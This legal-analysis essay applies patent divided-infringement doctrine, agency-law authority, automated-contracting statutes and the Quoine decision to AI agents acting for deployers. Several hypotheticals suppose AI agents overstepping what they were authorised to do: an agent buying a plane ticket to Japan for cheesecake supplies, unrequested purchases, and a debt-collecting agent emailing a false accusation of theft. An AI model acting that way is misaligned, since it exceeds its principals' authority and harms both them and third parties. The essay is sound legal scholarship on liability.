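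The question suits a jury because the answer depends on how two businesses actually dealt with each other, which their written terms may only partly show. But a patent owner does not always get to a jury. In *Lyda*, a 2016 decision listed by Klarquist, the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal of a complaint and required patent owners to plead facts from which a court can infer direction or control, or a joint enterprise. In *Medgraph*, later that year, it upheld a judgment entered for the defendant without a trial, because people could use the system without performing all the steps.

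The judges also said their list was incomplete. Other situations might arise in which one party should answer for another's steps, and courts should consider attribution "in the context of the particular facts presented". They had reason to avoid another closed list. The Supreme Court had hinted that the earlier test was too narrow, and some Federal Circuit judges had doubted it well before then. 717 Madison Place's *Divided Infringement Standard Still Evolving*, a blog post about the oral argument in *SiRF*, reports that Judge Clevenger suggested an employer's kind of control might be only one test among several. Judge Dyk wondered why a patent owner shouldn't be able to claim a method whose last step, switching on the machine, someone else performs.

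Limelight Networks objected that an open list gives businesses no fair warning. Direct infringement requires no knowledge of the patent, so a company may not learn that its customers' acts count as its own until a jury finds that they do. The court had also overruled any earlier decisions on which the May ruling depended, without naming them all. Limelight was an interested party, but the criticism is fair, because a business can check its contracts against the recognised categories but not against one that a court might add later. The open list helps a patent owner with a claim against the deployer of an AI agent, since few of the existing categories were designed with such software in mind.

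### Responsible for steps, not for another's infringement

In a footnote, the August 2015 judges called the court's own earlier use of "vicarious liability" a misnomer. Limelight's customers committed no wrong by tagging their own videos. They performed steps of the patented method, but Limelight was the only infringer because it was responsible for those steps as well as its own.

The judges had still borrowed their standard from vicarious liability law, and Limelight Networks argued that they had departed too far from it. Limelight said that when Congress creates a strict liability wrong without mentioning vicarious liability, courts should assume that the usual rules apply, and that those rules require a legal right to control the other person. Limelight had no such right, since its customers could take their videos elsewhere at any time. By its count, nine of the ten judges had earlier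 agreed that it was not liable under those rules. The footnote is a partial answer, because if nobody is being held liable for another's wrong, the usual rules are only an analogy and a court may adapt them. But the judges didn't explain there why the adapted standard shouldn't require a legal right to control, and they wrote little more on the point elsewhere in the opinion.

The footnote removes one difficulty with AI agents, which is that software can't commit a wrong. In patent law, the patent owner needs to show only that the software performed a step.

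### An AI agent as the other actor

No reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied this framework to an AI agent. Law360's *Biggest Rulings For Patent Attys In 2026* (2026), a midyear survey, highlights decisions on pleading induced infringement and on damages. The framework's wording is therefore the best available guide.

Under the tool rule, an AI agent's steps are the deployer's own, so there is nothing to attribute. A deployer might argue instead that its agent is autonomous enough to be a separate actor, so that the patent owner has to prove direction or control. This argument is attractive because most of the recognised ways to prove this would then fail. Software can't be a legal agent or contract to perform a step. The deployer may have a contract with the developer, but the promise in it is the developer's, and typing an instruction into the agent doesn't create a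 promise by anyone.

Joint enterprise doesn't apply either. An agent pursuing a deployer's goal could loosely be said to share the deployer's purpose, but it has no financial interest of its own in the result, even when it pays for things with the deployer's card. It also has no right to a voice in the enterprise's direction. Even if the deployer leaves it to make every decision for a month, the deployer can still change the goal or shut it down without its agreement.

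A patent owner would have to rely on the conditioning test or on the court's willingness to recognise new situations. The deployer chose the goal, supplied the accounts and could stop the work, which makes a respectable case for direction or control in the ordinary sense of the words. Still, it would be strange to require the owner to make that case. *Operational Agency* describes a hypothetical in which a person asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sets up several subordinate agents that copy large amounts of protected material. If those agents had instead carried out a patented method of data collection, with each performing one step, treating them as separate actors would turn one deployer's project into divided infringement. A deployer could then avoid a patent by splitting its software into more pieces. The August 2015 opinion does not support treating the agents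 as separate actors, because it dealt with businesses and their customers, and only persons can form a joint enterprise in its sense.

Klarquist notes that the cases don't settle who performs a step when a machine carries it out, for example when a customer's computer runs one company's software on another company's chip. A deployer could try to use that gap. In a 2019 dispute between IBM and Booking Holdings, the claims required a user's computer to store certain information. Booking's application sent an instruction requesting the storage, but the Federal Circuit held that "the user, or the device, or the browser's manufacturer" performed the step. The mention of a device gives only thin support to a deployer that wants its software treated as an actor, because the court had only to decide that Booking didn't perform the step, IBM had given up its argument under the conditioning test, and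 the decision is not a binding precedent. The device was also on the user's side of the transaction, whereas an AI agent works for the deployer.

The contract route may matter more when an AI agent deals with other companies. Suppose a debt-collecting agent signs up for another company's service that checks whether a card account holds enough money, and that check is a step in a patented method. The patent owner then needs a reason to attribute the check to the deployer. If the agreement binds the deployer, the owner can argue that the deployer contracted with another to perform the step, even though nobody at the deployer knew about the agreement. The deployer would reply that it bought a standard service at arm's length. *BMC* distinguished contracting out a step from arm's-length dealing, but the court has not said which of the two a purchase like this would be.

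## Conditioning a benefit on performance and setting its manner or timing

If a court decides that the debt-collecting agent merely bought a standard service, the contract route fails and the patent owner will probably turn to the conditioning test. Under the Federal Circuit's test in *Akamai*, the accused infringer must condition "participation in an activity or receipt of a benefit" on the performance of one or more steps of the patented method and must establish "the manner or timing of that performance".

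The judges found evidence for the first part in a standard contract that Limelight required every customer to sign. The contract required customers to tag their content by identifying, through whatever process Limelight currently used, the web address of each item they wanted the network to deliver. The evidence about serving the page itself was less direct. Limelight was not responsible under the contract for failures caused by a customer not serving its content, and its network did not have to perform if a customer's server was down. These terms did not order customers to serve pages, but a customer that wanted the service had to tag and serve, and the judges thought that was enough.

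For the second part, manner or timing, the judges looked at what happened after a customer signed. Limelight sent a welcome letter explaining that one of its technical account managers would lead the set-up. The letter also assigned the customer a hostname, a network address that the customer then built into its web pages, and that work included the tagging. Limelight supplied installation guidelines and step-by-step instructions, and customers who did not follow the steps precisely could not use the service. Its engineers helped with installation, tested the result and remained available if problems arose. The judges concluded that customers did not "merely take Limelight's guidance and act independently on their own".

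The Federal Circuit did not rank the evidence against Limelight in *Akamai v. Limelight*. The help from Limelight's engineers probably mattered least, since many software companies offer technical help. *The Federal Circuit's Divided Path on Divided Infringement* (Crouch, 2024) discusses *Centillion v. Qwest*, a 2011 case in which a telephone company gave its customers software and technical assistance, and the Federal Circuit still did not hold it responsible for their actions. The hostname is stronger evidence, because Limelight chose it and the customer had to use it.

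### Patients and airport screeners

In 2017 the Federal Circuit applied the test to doctors and their patients in *Eli Lilly v. Teva*, which concerned a method of giving the chemotherapy drug pemetrexed. Before the first dose, the patient had to receive specified amounts of folic acid and vitamin B12. Doctors gave the vitamin B12 and the drug, but patients took the folic acid themselves, with guidance from their doctors.

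Eli Lilly sued companies that wanted to sell generic versions of the drug, arguing that they would induce doctors to infringe. Inducement requires a direct infringer, so Eli Lilly had to show that the patients' step counted as the doctors'. It succeeded because the doctors made treatment depend on taking the folic acid and told patients how to take it. Patients have no legal duty to take the folic acid, and nothing physically prevents a doctor from giving the drug to someone who hasn't. But a condition can exist without a legal or technical requirement, as *Travel Sentry, Inc. v. David Tropp* (2017), on the legal database Midpage, summarises the ruling.

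*Travel Sentry v. Tropp*, decided that December, went further. Travel Sentry runs a system of luggage locks that travellers open with a combination. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that screens baggage, opens them with a master key, and its screeners recognise the locks by a red diamond. K&L Gates' *Travel Sentry* (2018) describes the steps of Tropp's patented method: supplying a lock with an identifying mark, marketing it as subject to a special screening procedure, having a screener recognise from the mark that the master key fits, and having the screener use the key if the bag needs opening. TSA performed the last two steps.

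Under its memorandum of understanding with TSA, Travel Sentry supplied keys and training materials, while TSA agreed only to make good-faith efforts to distribute and use the keys, according to Justia's summary of *Travel Sentry, Inc. v. Tropp* (2017). TSA took no responsibility for damaged bags and endorsed no particular system. Travel Sentry argued that it gave guidance but could not supervise or enforce anything, and that Congress required the screening regardless. The trial judge agreed that TSA's steps were not attributable to Travel Sentry and ended the case without a trial.

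The Federal Circuit reversed that result, mainly because it defined the activity more narrowly. The trial judge had treated the activity as luggage screening in general, which TSA could carry out without Travel Sentry's locks. The appeal judges treated it as screening luggage that TSA knows it can open with the master keys. TSA could not do this, or gain the ability to open and relock those bags with a key, unless its screeners used the keys Travel Sentry supplied. For much the same reason, the judges thought a jury could find that Travel Sentry had set the manner of TSA's performance.

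This reasoning is close to circular. If the benefit is being able to open a bag with a key, using the key is necessarily a condition of the benefit, and a patent owner could describe the result of almost any step this way. The judges limited the problem somewhat by relying on the objectives of the memorandum, which included using the keys on screened luggage. They also decided only that a jury could find for Tropp, not that Travel Sentry had infringed.

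IPBiz's *Appellant Tropp prevails at CAFC in Travel Sentry case* (2017) reprints the judges' description of a "common thread" in the three cases, which is that someone who wants certain benefits can get them only by performing steps the defendant has identified, on terms the defendant has prescribed. The judges found further support in Travel Sentry's ability to stop or limit TSA's performance by ending the agreement, refusing to replace lost keys, or redesigning the locks so that the old keys no longer worked.

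### Customers who could skip the step

In *PerDiemCo LLC v. Geotab Inc.* (2016), a dispute about software for tracking company vehicles, the Eastern District of Texas did not attribute customers' actions to Geotab. The patented method required someone to define an access code and how certain information related to a zone or to an object's location. Geotab's customers did this when they sorted their vehicles and users into groups. PerDiem argued that Geotab's software determined what data customers could enter and how, and that customers did not receive the service's full benefit until they entered the data.

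Judge Gilstrap was willing to accept the first argument but not the second. He wrote that software always becomes more useful as people explore more of its functions, and that this was not what the Federal Circuit had meant by conditioning participation. He contrasted Geotab with Limelight, whose contract set out the steps customers had to perform.

The Federal Circuit reached a similar result in *Medgraph, Inc. v. Medtronic, Inc.*, a December 2016 opinion by Judge Lourie. Patients used Medtronic's system to upload blood sugar readings and share them with their doctors. One step of the patented method was making sure that the patient was detached from the measuring device after each reading. Medtronic did not shut out patients who stayed attached, and it gave them no incentive to detach. It benefited when they wore its continuous monitor, which stays on between readings. Patients also did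 not have to share data through the system, because they could bring the device or a printed report to the doctor's office.

In *Akamai*, *Eli Lilly* and *Travel Sentry*, anyone who skipped the step lost the benefit, at least as the court defined it. Geotab's customers and Medtronic's patients could skip it and still have a working product. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how a court defines the benefit, and *PerDiem* might be harder for Geotab to win today. A patent owner could follow *Travel Sentry* and argue that the benefit was a view of the fleet sorted into groups, which customers could get only by creating groups. Geotab could reply that it had no agreement with its customers comparable to Travel Sentry's memorandum with TSA. Medtronic's position is safer because patients gained nothing from Medtronic by detaching the device.

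A contractual duty does not always help the patent owner either. In *CloudofChange, LLC v. NCR Corporation*, Judge Stoll (2024) considered a patent on a web-based system that shops use to design the screens of their tills. NCR ran the servers, and its contract made merchants responsible for maintaining an internet connection, one of the claimed components. A jury awarded CloudofChange $13.2 million, and the trial judge upheld the verdict because of that contractual duty.

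The Federal Circuit reversed. The claims covered a system, so the patent owner had to show that NCR directed merchants to put the whole system into use. But merchants subscribed, downloaded the software and started using it "of their own accord". Crouch explains that a method claim requires a step-by-step analysis. If the only missing step of a method had been maintaining an internet connection, the same contract would have been much stronger evidence against NCR.

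### What an AI agent could stand to gain

The conditioning test would matter for an AI agent's own steps only if a court set aside the tool rule and treated the agent as a separate actor. The patent owner would then have to identify an activity or benefit that the deployer could withhold from the agent.

An AI agent has no property or legal interests of its own that a benefit could improve. Its lack of feelings alone does not rule out a benefit, since TSA has no feelings either and the Federal Circuit still thought it had benefited. But an agency has a budget and a public reputation, so it can be better or worse off, and it can walk away from an agreement. Limelight's customers could go to a competitor, and a patient can refuse treatment. In each of these cases, the benefit gave someone with other options a reason to do as the defendant wanted.

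Training rewards resemble a benefit mostly in name, because the model receives nothing it can keep or spend. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI agents, the developer has a model attempt many tasks, and a program gives each attempt a score, or reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is closer to SiRF programming its chips than to a doctor withholding treatment. It also usually involves the wrong defendant, since the developer trains the model before the deployer puts it to work. Rewards may be evidence of how the developer shaped the agent's behaviour, but not that the deployer offered it a benefit.

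Completing the task is not a benefit to the agent either. A deployer can make completion depend on charging a card by instructing its agent to treat a debt as collected only when the card payment has gone through. But the money goes to the deployer, and the agent gains nothing from finishing. If completion counted as a benefit to the agent, every instruction would include a benefit, and the first part of the test would not exclude any of them.

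Permissions come closer to meeting the test. Suppose a patented method includes checking a customer's identity, and the deployer locks the payment tool until the agent has done that check. The deployer has then made participation in an activity depend on performance of the step, almost exactly as the test requires, and the agent cannot take the payment without performing it. But the Federal Circuit wrote the test to attribute the actions of a "third party", and here there is only the deployer's software. The lock is better evidence that the deployer arranged for its own equipment to perform the step than that it controlled someone else.

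Even if a court accepted permissions as an equivalent, it would often find the first part unproved. An agent told only to collect a debt can send a letter, propose instalments or take a card payment by telephone. If only one of these methods is patented, the agent can use another and still finish the task, much as Medtronic's patients could share their readings another way. The patent owner would have to define the activity as collecting debts by telephone, even though nobody at the deployer had described it that way.

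### How much detail the deployer must set

The second part of the test requires the deployer to have set the manner or timing of the claimed step itself. Setting limits on the job as a whole is not enough, so a court has to compare each of the deployer's settings with the wording of the claim.

A method might include a step in which a caller is asked for a card number. The deployer may have written a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives with every task. If those instructions require the agent to ask for the card number before the amount and supply the words to use, the deployer has set the manner of the step at least as closely as Limelight did. If they only require the agent to be polite and recover as much as it can, the deployer has said almost nothing about the step. A spending limit usually adds little, because it may rule out an expensive way of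 contacting the customer but doesn't determine how the agent uses a cheaper one.

Schedules are harder to classify. Timing alone can satisfy the second part because the test is "manner or timing", although Lourie once quoted it in *Medgraph* as "manner and timing". A deployer that starts its agent at nine every morning sets the timing of the run but not necessarily that of the prompt, since the agent may decide to call nobody that day. But if the claimed step is to check an account once a day, and the deployer has scheduled that check, the schedule sets the timing of the step.

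Limiting an agent to a few tools can indirectly set the manner of its performance. If the only payment tool accepts a card number in one format and then an amount, an agent that decides to take a payment has no choice about how to enter the details. Judge Gilstrap was willing to assume that this kind of restriction set the manner for Geotab's customers, and Travel Sentry's master keys also worked in only one way. An agent with a general web browser, however, can look for another payment service or a different way to collect the money.

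The cases do not require the defendant to settle every detail. Limelight's customers decided what to tag, and TSA decided which bags to open, but in both cases the defendant had identified the step for them in advance. A deployer gives no such guidance when its agent adopts a patented sequence as its own subgoal. A test based on detailed instructions would therefore favor the deployer, and it may give deployers a reason to write fewer instructions.

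A patent owner could point out that the agent's own plan specifies the manner and timing in full. This helps the patent owner only if the plan counts as the deployer's. But if it does, the steps the agent then takes presumably count as the deployer's too, and the patent owner no longer needs the conditioning test.

### When an agent sets terms for someone else

The conditioning test fits much better when an AI agent deals with a person or another company. Suppose a shop's agent hires self-employed couriers through an app. It tells each courier that the shop will pay for a delivery once the courier has photographed the parcel on the doorstep, with the house number visible, within a minute of leaving it there. Suppose also that a patented method of confirming deliveries consists of assigning a courier, photographing the parcel at the door, matching the photograph to the address and releasing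 the payment. The courier takes the photograph, and the agent performs the other steps.

The patent owner must first show that the agent's demand counts as the shop's, because the test requires the alleged infringer to have set the condition, and the alleged infringer is the shop. The patent owner must then show that the demand meets the conditioning test, so that the courier's photograph also counts as the shop's.

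The conditioning test is straightforward to apply here because a courier who takes no photograph gets no pay, and the agent has set both how and when to take it. Couriers may be free to refuse every job, which does not by itself rule out attribution, since TSA was also free to do without Travel Sentry's keys.

The shop has more room to dispute the demand. It could say that nobody there thought of the photograph rule, and that a company cannot "condition" payment on something without deciding to. Limelight wrote its own contract and Travel Sentry knowingly made its agreement with TSA, so people chose the condition in both cases. But under the tool rule the agent's messages are the shop's own, and direct infringement requires no intent. K&L Gates also reports that the Federal Circuit, in *Travel Sentry*, rejected the trial judge's reliance on whether the company had "masterminded" the whole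 process. The shop would therefore probably lose this argument if its agent invented the rule while arranging the deliveries it was given to arrange. It would have a better defence if a hacker had taken over the agent and inserted the rule.

The patent owner should not need to prove a binding contract between the shop and the courier. The agent's authority to commit the shop to paying matters if the courier sues for the money, but the conditioning test depends on whether the courier had to take the photograph to be paid. If the shop's accounts system paid every courier at midnight regardless of what the agent had told them, *Medgraph* would help the shop, because a courier could skip the photograph and still be paid. The patent owner might answer that the couriers believed the agent, but *Medgraph* concerned users who were openly free to skip the steps, so it doesn't settle whether a false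 threat of nonpayment is enough.

Proof may also be harder than it was against Limelight, whose standard contract applied to every customer. An AI agent might require a photograph from one courier, a signature from another and nothing from a third. The patent owner would need records showing which couriers received the demand and performed the step. Because people used Geotab's system 100,000 times a day, the judge in *PerDiem* allowed an inference that at least one customer had performed a step. Similar evidence could show that some courier took a photograph, but not that the agent had made payment depend on it.

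The same analysis applies if the courier is a company whose own AI agent operates a delivery drone. Under the tool rule, when the drone takes the photograph, that is the courier company's act. The conditioning test can then attribute that act to the shop if the shop's agent made payment depend on it and set its manner or timing. Neither agent has to be a legal person for the test to apply.

Almost every buyer makes payment depend on the seller's performance, so the first part of the test would be easy to meet when the debt-collecting agent pays another company to check a card account. The second part is harder to meet, because the card-checking company decides how to carry out its checks. A patent owner could argue that the agent sets the timing whenever it sends a request, but that reasoning would make many online customers responsible for steps inside their suppliers' systems. The judges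 in *Travel Sentry* referred to terms "prescribed by the defendant", which gives courts a reason to require more than an order for a standard service.

The card-checking company could be in Limelight's position. If it requires customers to submit card details in a particular format, and submitting them is a claimed step, the agent's submission counts first as the deployer's act and then, under the conditioning test, as the company's. If the company performs the other steps, it is the direct infringer, and the deployer is not liable, just as Limelight's customers were not. Under a system claim, the deployer could be the infringer instead of the company. Stoll held that NCR's merchants used the claimed system because they started the requests at their tills and benefited from the results. A deployer whose agent sends the request and who receives the result could likewise be using the whole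 system.

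## Authority: when an agent's deals and statements bind the deployer

Suppose the shop refuses to pay a courier for taking the photograph its AI agent requested. The courier will argue that the shop promised to pay, and the buyer of the half-price product would make a similar argument. A person's promise on behalf of a business binds the business if that person had authority, which in agency law means the power to create legal rights and duties for someone else.

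### How one person binds another

A legal agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal conveyed, that the principal wants it done. The authority is express if the principal spelled it out, as when a shop owner tells an assistant to sell a vase for $100. It is implied if the act is a necessary or incidental part of what the principal asked for, as when the assistant also agrees to wrap the vase.

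Apparent authority requires the outsider to reasonably believe that the person they are dealing with has authority, and the belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. If the owner calls the assistant "sales manager" but has privately forbidden discounts, a customer who negotiates 10% off can hold the shop to it. *Agency reimagined* (2026), from the Australian law firm Thomson Geer, describes a similar rule in Australia, where a company's internal limits are irrelevant unless the company has told the other side about them.

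Estoppel can make a person liable for a deal even if they never indicated that anyone had authority to make it. The outsider must have justifiably changed position to their own detriment because they believed the deal was made on that person's behalf. The person must also have caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known of it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. An owner who watches a stranger take deposits at the shop's counter and does nothing may be liable to the customers who paid.

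A principal ratifies an unauthorized act done on their behalf if they later accept the result, knowing the material facts. If the assistant sells the vase for $60 without permission and the owner knowingly banks the money, the owner has ratified the sale and has to hand over the vase.

These rules cover statements as well as deals. If answering customers' questions is part of the assistant's job, its answers count as the shop's. Air Canada argued in *Moffatt* that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", which is the opposite of the rule in agency law.

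### Whose beliefs count

Actual authority requires a legal agent to agree to act for the principal and to believe that the principal wants the particular act, and both requirements presuppose a mind. A court could apply part of the belief requirement to software by asking what a reasonable person with the same instructions and information would have believed. But according to a Restatement comment that Desai and Riedl quote, there is no authority if the agent "did not believe" that the principal's grant covered the act, even if that belief would have been reasonable. Kolt points out that scientists have not settled how to establish what an AI agent "knows", and its beliefs are no easier to establish. A court would probably have to drop the requirement of actual belief.

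Apparent authority is easier to apply to software because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. The American Law Institute's definition covers "an agent or other actor", so the actor need not be a legal agent. If the owner let the software handle sales and the buyer of the half-price product reasonably thought it could set the price, the main elements are present. Half price may look like a promotion, but an extreme price, such as $1 for a new car, can make the buyer's belief unreasonable.

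The buyer's belief must also be traceable to the shop. A human assistant can't create authority merely by claiming to have it, so a buyer can't rely solely on the assistant saying "I'm allowed to give you half off." With software, however, the tool rule makes the message the shop's own, so a court that applies the rule has little need for apparent authority. It only has to consider whether a reasonable buyer would have taken the offer as genuine.

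Apparent authority is harder to apply when two AI agents deal with each other. If the buyer's agent accepts the price and nobody on the buyer's side sees it, no person believed anything about this sale. When setting up the agent, the buyer may have assumed that shops in general authorise their software to quote prices, but this shop did nothing to cause that belief.

Estoppel applies to autonomous agents about as well as apparent authority does, since it depends on the deployer's conduct and the outsider's reliance. It helps fewer people, though, because a buyer must do more than read a quotation to qualify. Turning down another seller's offer because of the quoted price may be enough.

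Ratification requires knowledge only on the principal's side. It also assumes that someone else acted, but under the tool rule no one else did. This difference may matter little in practice. If a deployer discovers that its agent has ordered 500 chairs and then starts selling them, it will struggle to deny the purchase under either rule.

Some products ask users to approve what an AI agent has already done. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper written for an AI conference, warns that providers could use such approvals to present a harmful outcome as the user's decision. The requirement that users know what they are approving gives them some protection. Clicking "OK" on a summary of twelve completed purchases doesn't show that the user knew the prices, although a user who chose not to look may have accepted the risk.

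### A goal without steps

Principals rarely specify every step, and implied authority covers the steps they leave out. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who, at 3 p.m., gives an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The employer picks up the phone before the assistant can ask any questions. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS charges $100 and the US Postal Service $75. The assistant probably had the authority to do this, because the employer stressed the urgency and set no budget.

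*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) considers a similar errand with a $100 limit. Choosing a $95 service over a $75 one is likely reasonable, but an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. An AI agent has no money, so the deployer would bear that cost unless it could recover the money from the developer.

Implied authority can also cover subgoals. Desai and Riedl cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), in which a federal court in Texas held that authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with their housing and transport. Housing was a natural part of hiring because few people could take a job there without somewhere to live.

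An act is authorised only if the legal agent can reasonably think that the principal would want it. Desai and Riedl give the example of an AI agent that is asked to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan. The trip would help to get the ingredients, and nobody had forbidden it, but no sensible assistant would think that the person wanted it. A subgoal is therefore not authorised merely because it serves the goal.

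An agent's ability to do something does not give it the authority to do it. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who wrote that the purpose for which people may use delegated power is narrower than the purposes for which they can use it. An AI agent with a browser and a payment card, for example, can buy almost anything, whether or not its deployer authorized the purchase. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that the technical protocols that identify AI agents can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not under what legal authority it acted.

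Most disputes, including any over the instruction to make $1 million on a retail platform, will fall between the examples of the workers' housing and the ticket to Japan. Kolt explains that under the Restatement, a legal agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and may sometimes have to ask. He suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often, though frequent questions make delegating less useful. A principal who instead gives an agent wide discretion has to accept reasonable uses of it, including ones the principal later regrets.

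Circumstances can also change after the principal gives an instruction, and actual authority ends when the legal agent should realise that the principal would no longer agree. Riedl and Desai discuss an AI agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. They suggest that an instruction to buy groceries may imply an instruction to get the best price, but that during a bird flu outbreak it is hard to tell whether the user would rather pay more or go without eggs. The grocer probably doesn't have to work this out, because apparent authority lasts as long as the outsider can reasonably believe the agent is authorised. The user may therefore owe the money even if the purchase was a mistake.

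### Whether the analogy misleads

Scholars disagree about how far these rules can guide the treatment of software. Kolt uses agency law to identify the problems that AI agents cause, but doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties will work on them as they do on people. Desai and Riedl call it a mistake to equate software with a human agent, partly because the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter software. They would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve.

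Their solution relies partly on the interfaces through which programs deal with one another. An AI agent can't buy two pints of blueberries from a shop's website unless the shop's system accepts the order, so the shop has a chance to stop a suspicious one. This safeguard is useful when the other side wants to catch errors, but a buyer who has just received a half-price offer has no interest in doing so.

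*Agents Aren't Agents* objects that a legal agent owes undivided loyalty to one principal, but several companies and the user all shape what an AI agent does. It also points out that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different days, so neither principals nor outsiders can "confidently infer authority".

The argument about loyalty is a good reason not to assume that software owes its user a legal agent's duties. It is less relevant to whether a shop must honour a quoted price, because apparent authority exists to protect outsiders, an aim of agency law that the paper itself describes as often overlooked. The argument about variability is also weaker from the customer's side. A customer sees the result of only one run of the prompt and can reasonably rely on the quoted price if it is plausible.

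The paper helps identify the parties. In one example, a traveller who tells an airline's AI agent to book a flight for under $300 is a third party dealing with the airline, though the traveller may feel like the principal. In another, a literary agency uses AI agents to pitch an author's work to publishers. The agency can be the author's legal agent, and the software is its tool. The ordinary rules of authority then apply between the author and the agency, and nobody has to decide what the software believed.

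Making actual authority a condition of every deal that software makes could also leave the outsider with nobody to sue, because software, unlike a human agent, can't become personally liable for exceeding its authority.

### Statutes on automated contracts

Legislation avoids much of this debate for ordinary sales. Section 9 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person". That wording leaves open when a program's output counts as someone's act, but the official comment includes the actions of a person's electronic agent, such as a computer that orders goods when stock runs low. According to the comment, the section doesn't change existing attribution law but ensures that nobody attributes the record to the machine.

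Under *Section 14*, as enacted by the Massachusetts General Court, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. This removes the objection that no human agreed, but the section assumes that each electronic agent already belongs to a party. The Maine Legislature's version leaves the terms of the contract to other law.

The Act gives less protection to a deployer whose own agent makes a mistake. Under section 10, a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 while ordering from a shop's software can cancel the order if the software offered no chance to correct the error, and if the customer promptly reports it, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. When the software makes the error, the result depends on any security procedure the parties agreed to use, and otherwise on the general law of mistake. A shop whose software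 accidentally sold goods at half price would usually have to show that the buyer had reason to know of the mistake.

The drafters mainly had fixed programs in mind, but they foresaw software that might "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent in light of such developments. A deployer could cite this comment to argue for treating autonomous software differently, but a court could just as naturally use it to bring that software within the definition.

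New York is the only state that has not adopted the Act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a blog post by the law firm Proskauer. Parties to interstate deals there can rely on a federal statute from 2000, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN. Under E-SIGN, a court cannot reject a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute supplies no test for attribution, so a court has to find one elsewhere, for instance in agency law or the tool rule.

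The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the United Nations commission on international trade law, has a more explicit rule. The commission adopted it in July 2024 as a template, which has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the contracting parties have agreed on. If there is none, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Attribution does not fail merely because the outcome was unexpected. The model law also covers non-deterministic systems, whose output can differ for the same input.

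Article 8 protects the deployer from some surprises. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side can't rely on an action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it. The buyer could probably rely on the half-price sale, because it could be taken for a promotion, but might not be able to rely on a sale at a hundredth of the normal price. A deployer that had already seen its agent make errors like that, however, would find it hard to argue that it could not have expected another.

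The words "for that purpose" leave room for an argument about subgoals. If a shop asks an AI agent only to research competitors and the agent buys a database subscription, the shop could say that it used the agent for research, not for making contracts. The database company could reply that this is just another way of saying the purchase was unexpected. That reply would be stronger if the shop had given the agent a payment card.

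Businesses can settle such points between themselves by contract, without waiting for legislation. The *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* comes from a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL to write terms that companies can put in their own contracts. Those terms could set out the agreed procedure to which Article 7 gives priority, but they would not help anyone who has no agreement with the deployer.

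### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

Even when a contract is clearly the deployer's, its validity may depend on what the deployer knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this issue in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using software that set its prices automatically. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but did not update every system that depended on them, and its own trading program stopped placing new orders.

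When there were too few orders to guide its pricing, B2C2's software offered ether at a fallback price of ten bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system calculated that some customers' loans no longer had enough security and automatically bought ether for those customers at the best price available. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

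The judges readily treated the trades as contracts between B2C2 and the buyers, although nobody on either side knew about them when they happened. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers were mistaken. Under Singapore common law, this defence requires a mistake about a term of the contract, and the other party must actually have known of the mistake. The majority found that the buyers were mistaken only about how the exchange would operate, which was not a term.

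To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority considered what Maxime Boonen, who had designed its software, knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. Boonen had chosen the fallback price, but the majority did not find that he knew no one would trade at that price except by mistake. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

This method suited B2C2's program because it was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. Boonen had written the ten-bitcoin price into it, so the judges could examine why he chose that number. The trial judge had taken a similar approach but left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

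A court has much less to examine when an AI agent makes the deal, because the developer and the deployer may never have considered it. Suppose a travel company's agent finds $900 flights mistakenly priced at $9 and buys forty of them. The airline might find nobody who knew about the mistake. Under the majority's method, the travel company might then keep the tickets because no one there had looked at the price.

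Jonathan Mance, dissenting in *Quoine*, would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he concluded that the error was obvious. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law similarly refers to what the other party could reasonably be expected to have known. Such a test is easier to apply to an AI agent because the court doesn't have to find a person who foresaw the deal, but the court may treat the deployer as knowing something that nobody there knew.

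If an AI agent's log notes that $9 is probably a pricing error and then records the purchase, the airline will use the log to argue that the travel company knew about the error. Agency law often treats a legal agent's knowledge as the principal's, but this rule assumes the agent is a person. Under the tool rule, the note is a record in the company's files, and a court would have to decide whether a record that nobody had read counts as knowledge.

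## Employer liability: control over the work and scope of employment

A deployer may also face claims from people who never agreed to anything with its AI agent. Suppose the shop's debt-collecting agent emails a customer's employer that the customer is a thief, although she paid months ago. She wants damages for libel, which is a tort. If a human employee of the shop had sent the email, she could rely on respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), the rule that makes employers vicariously liable for their employees.

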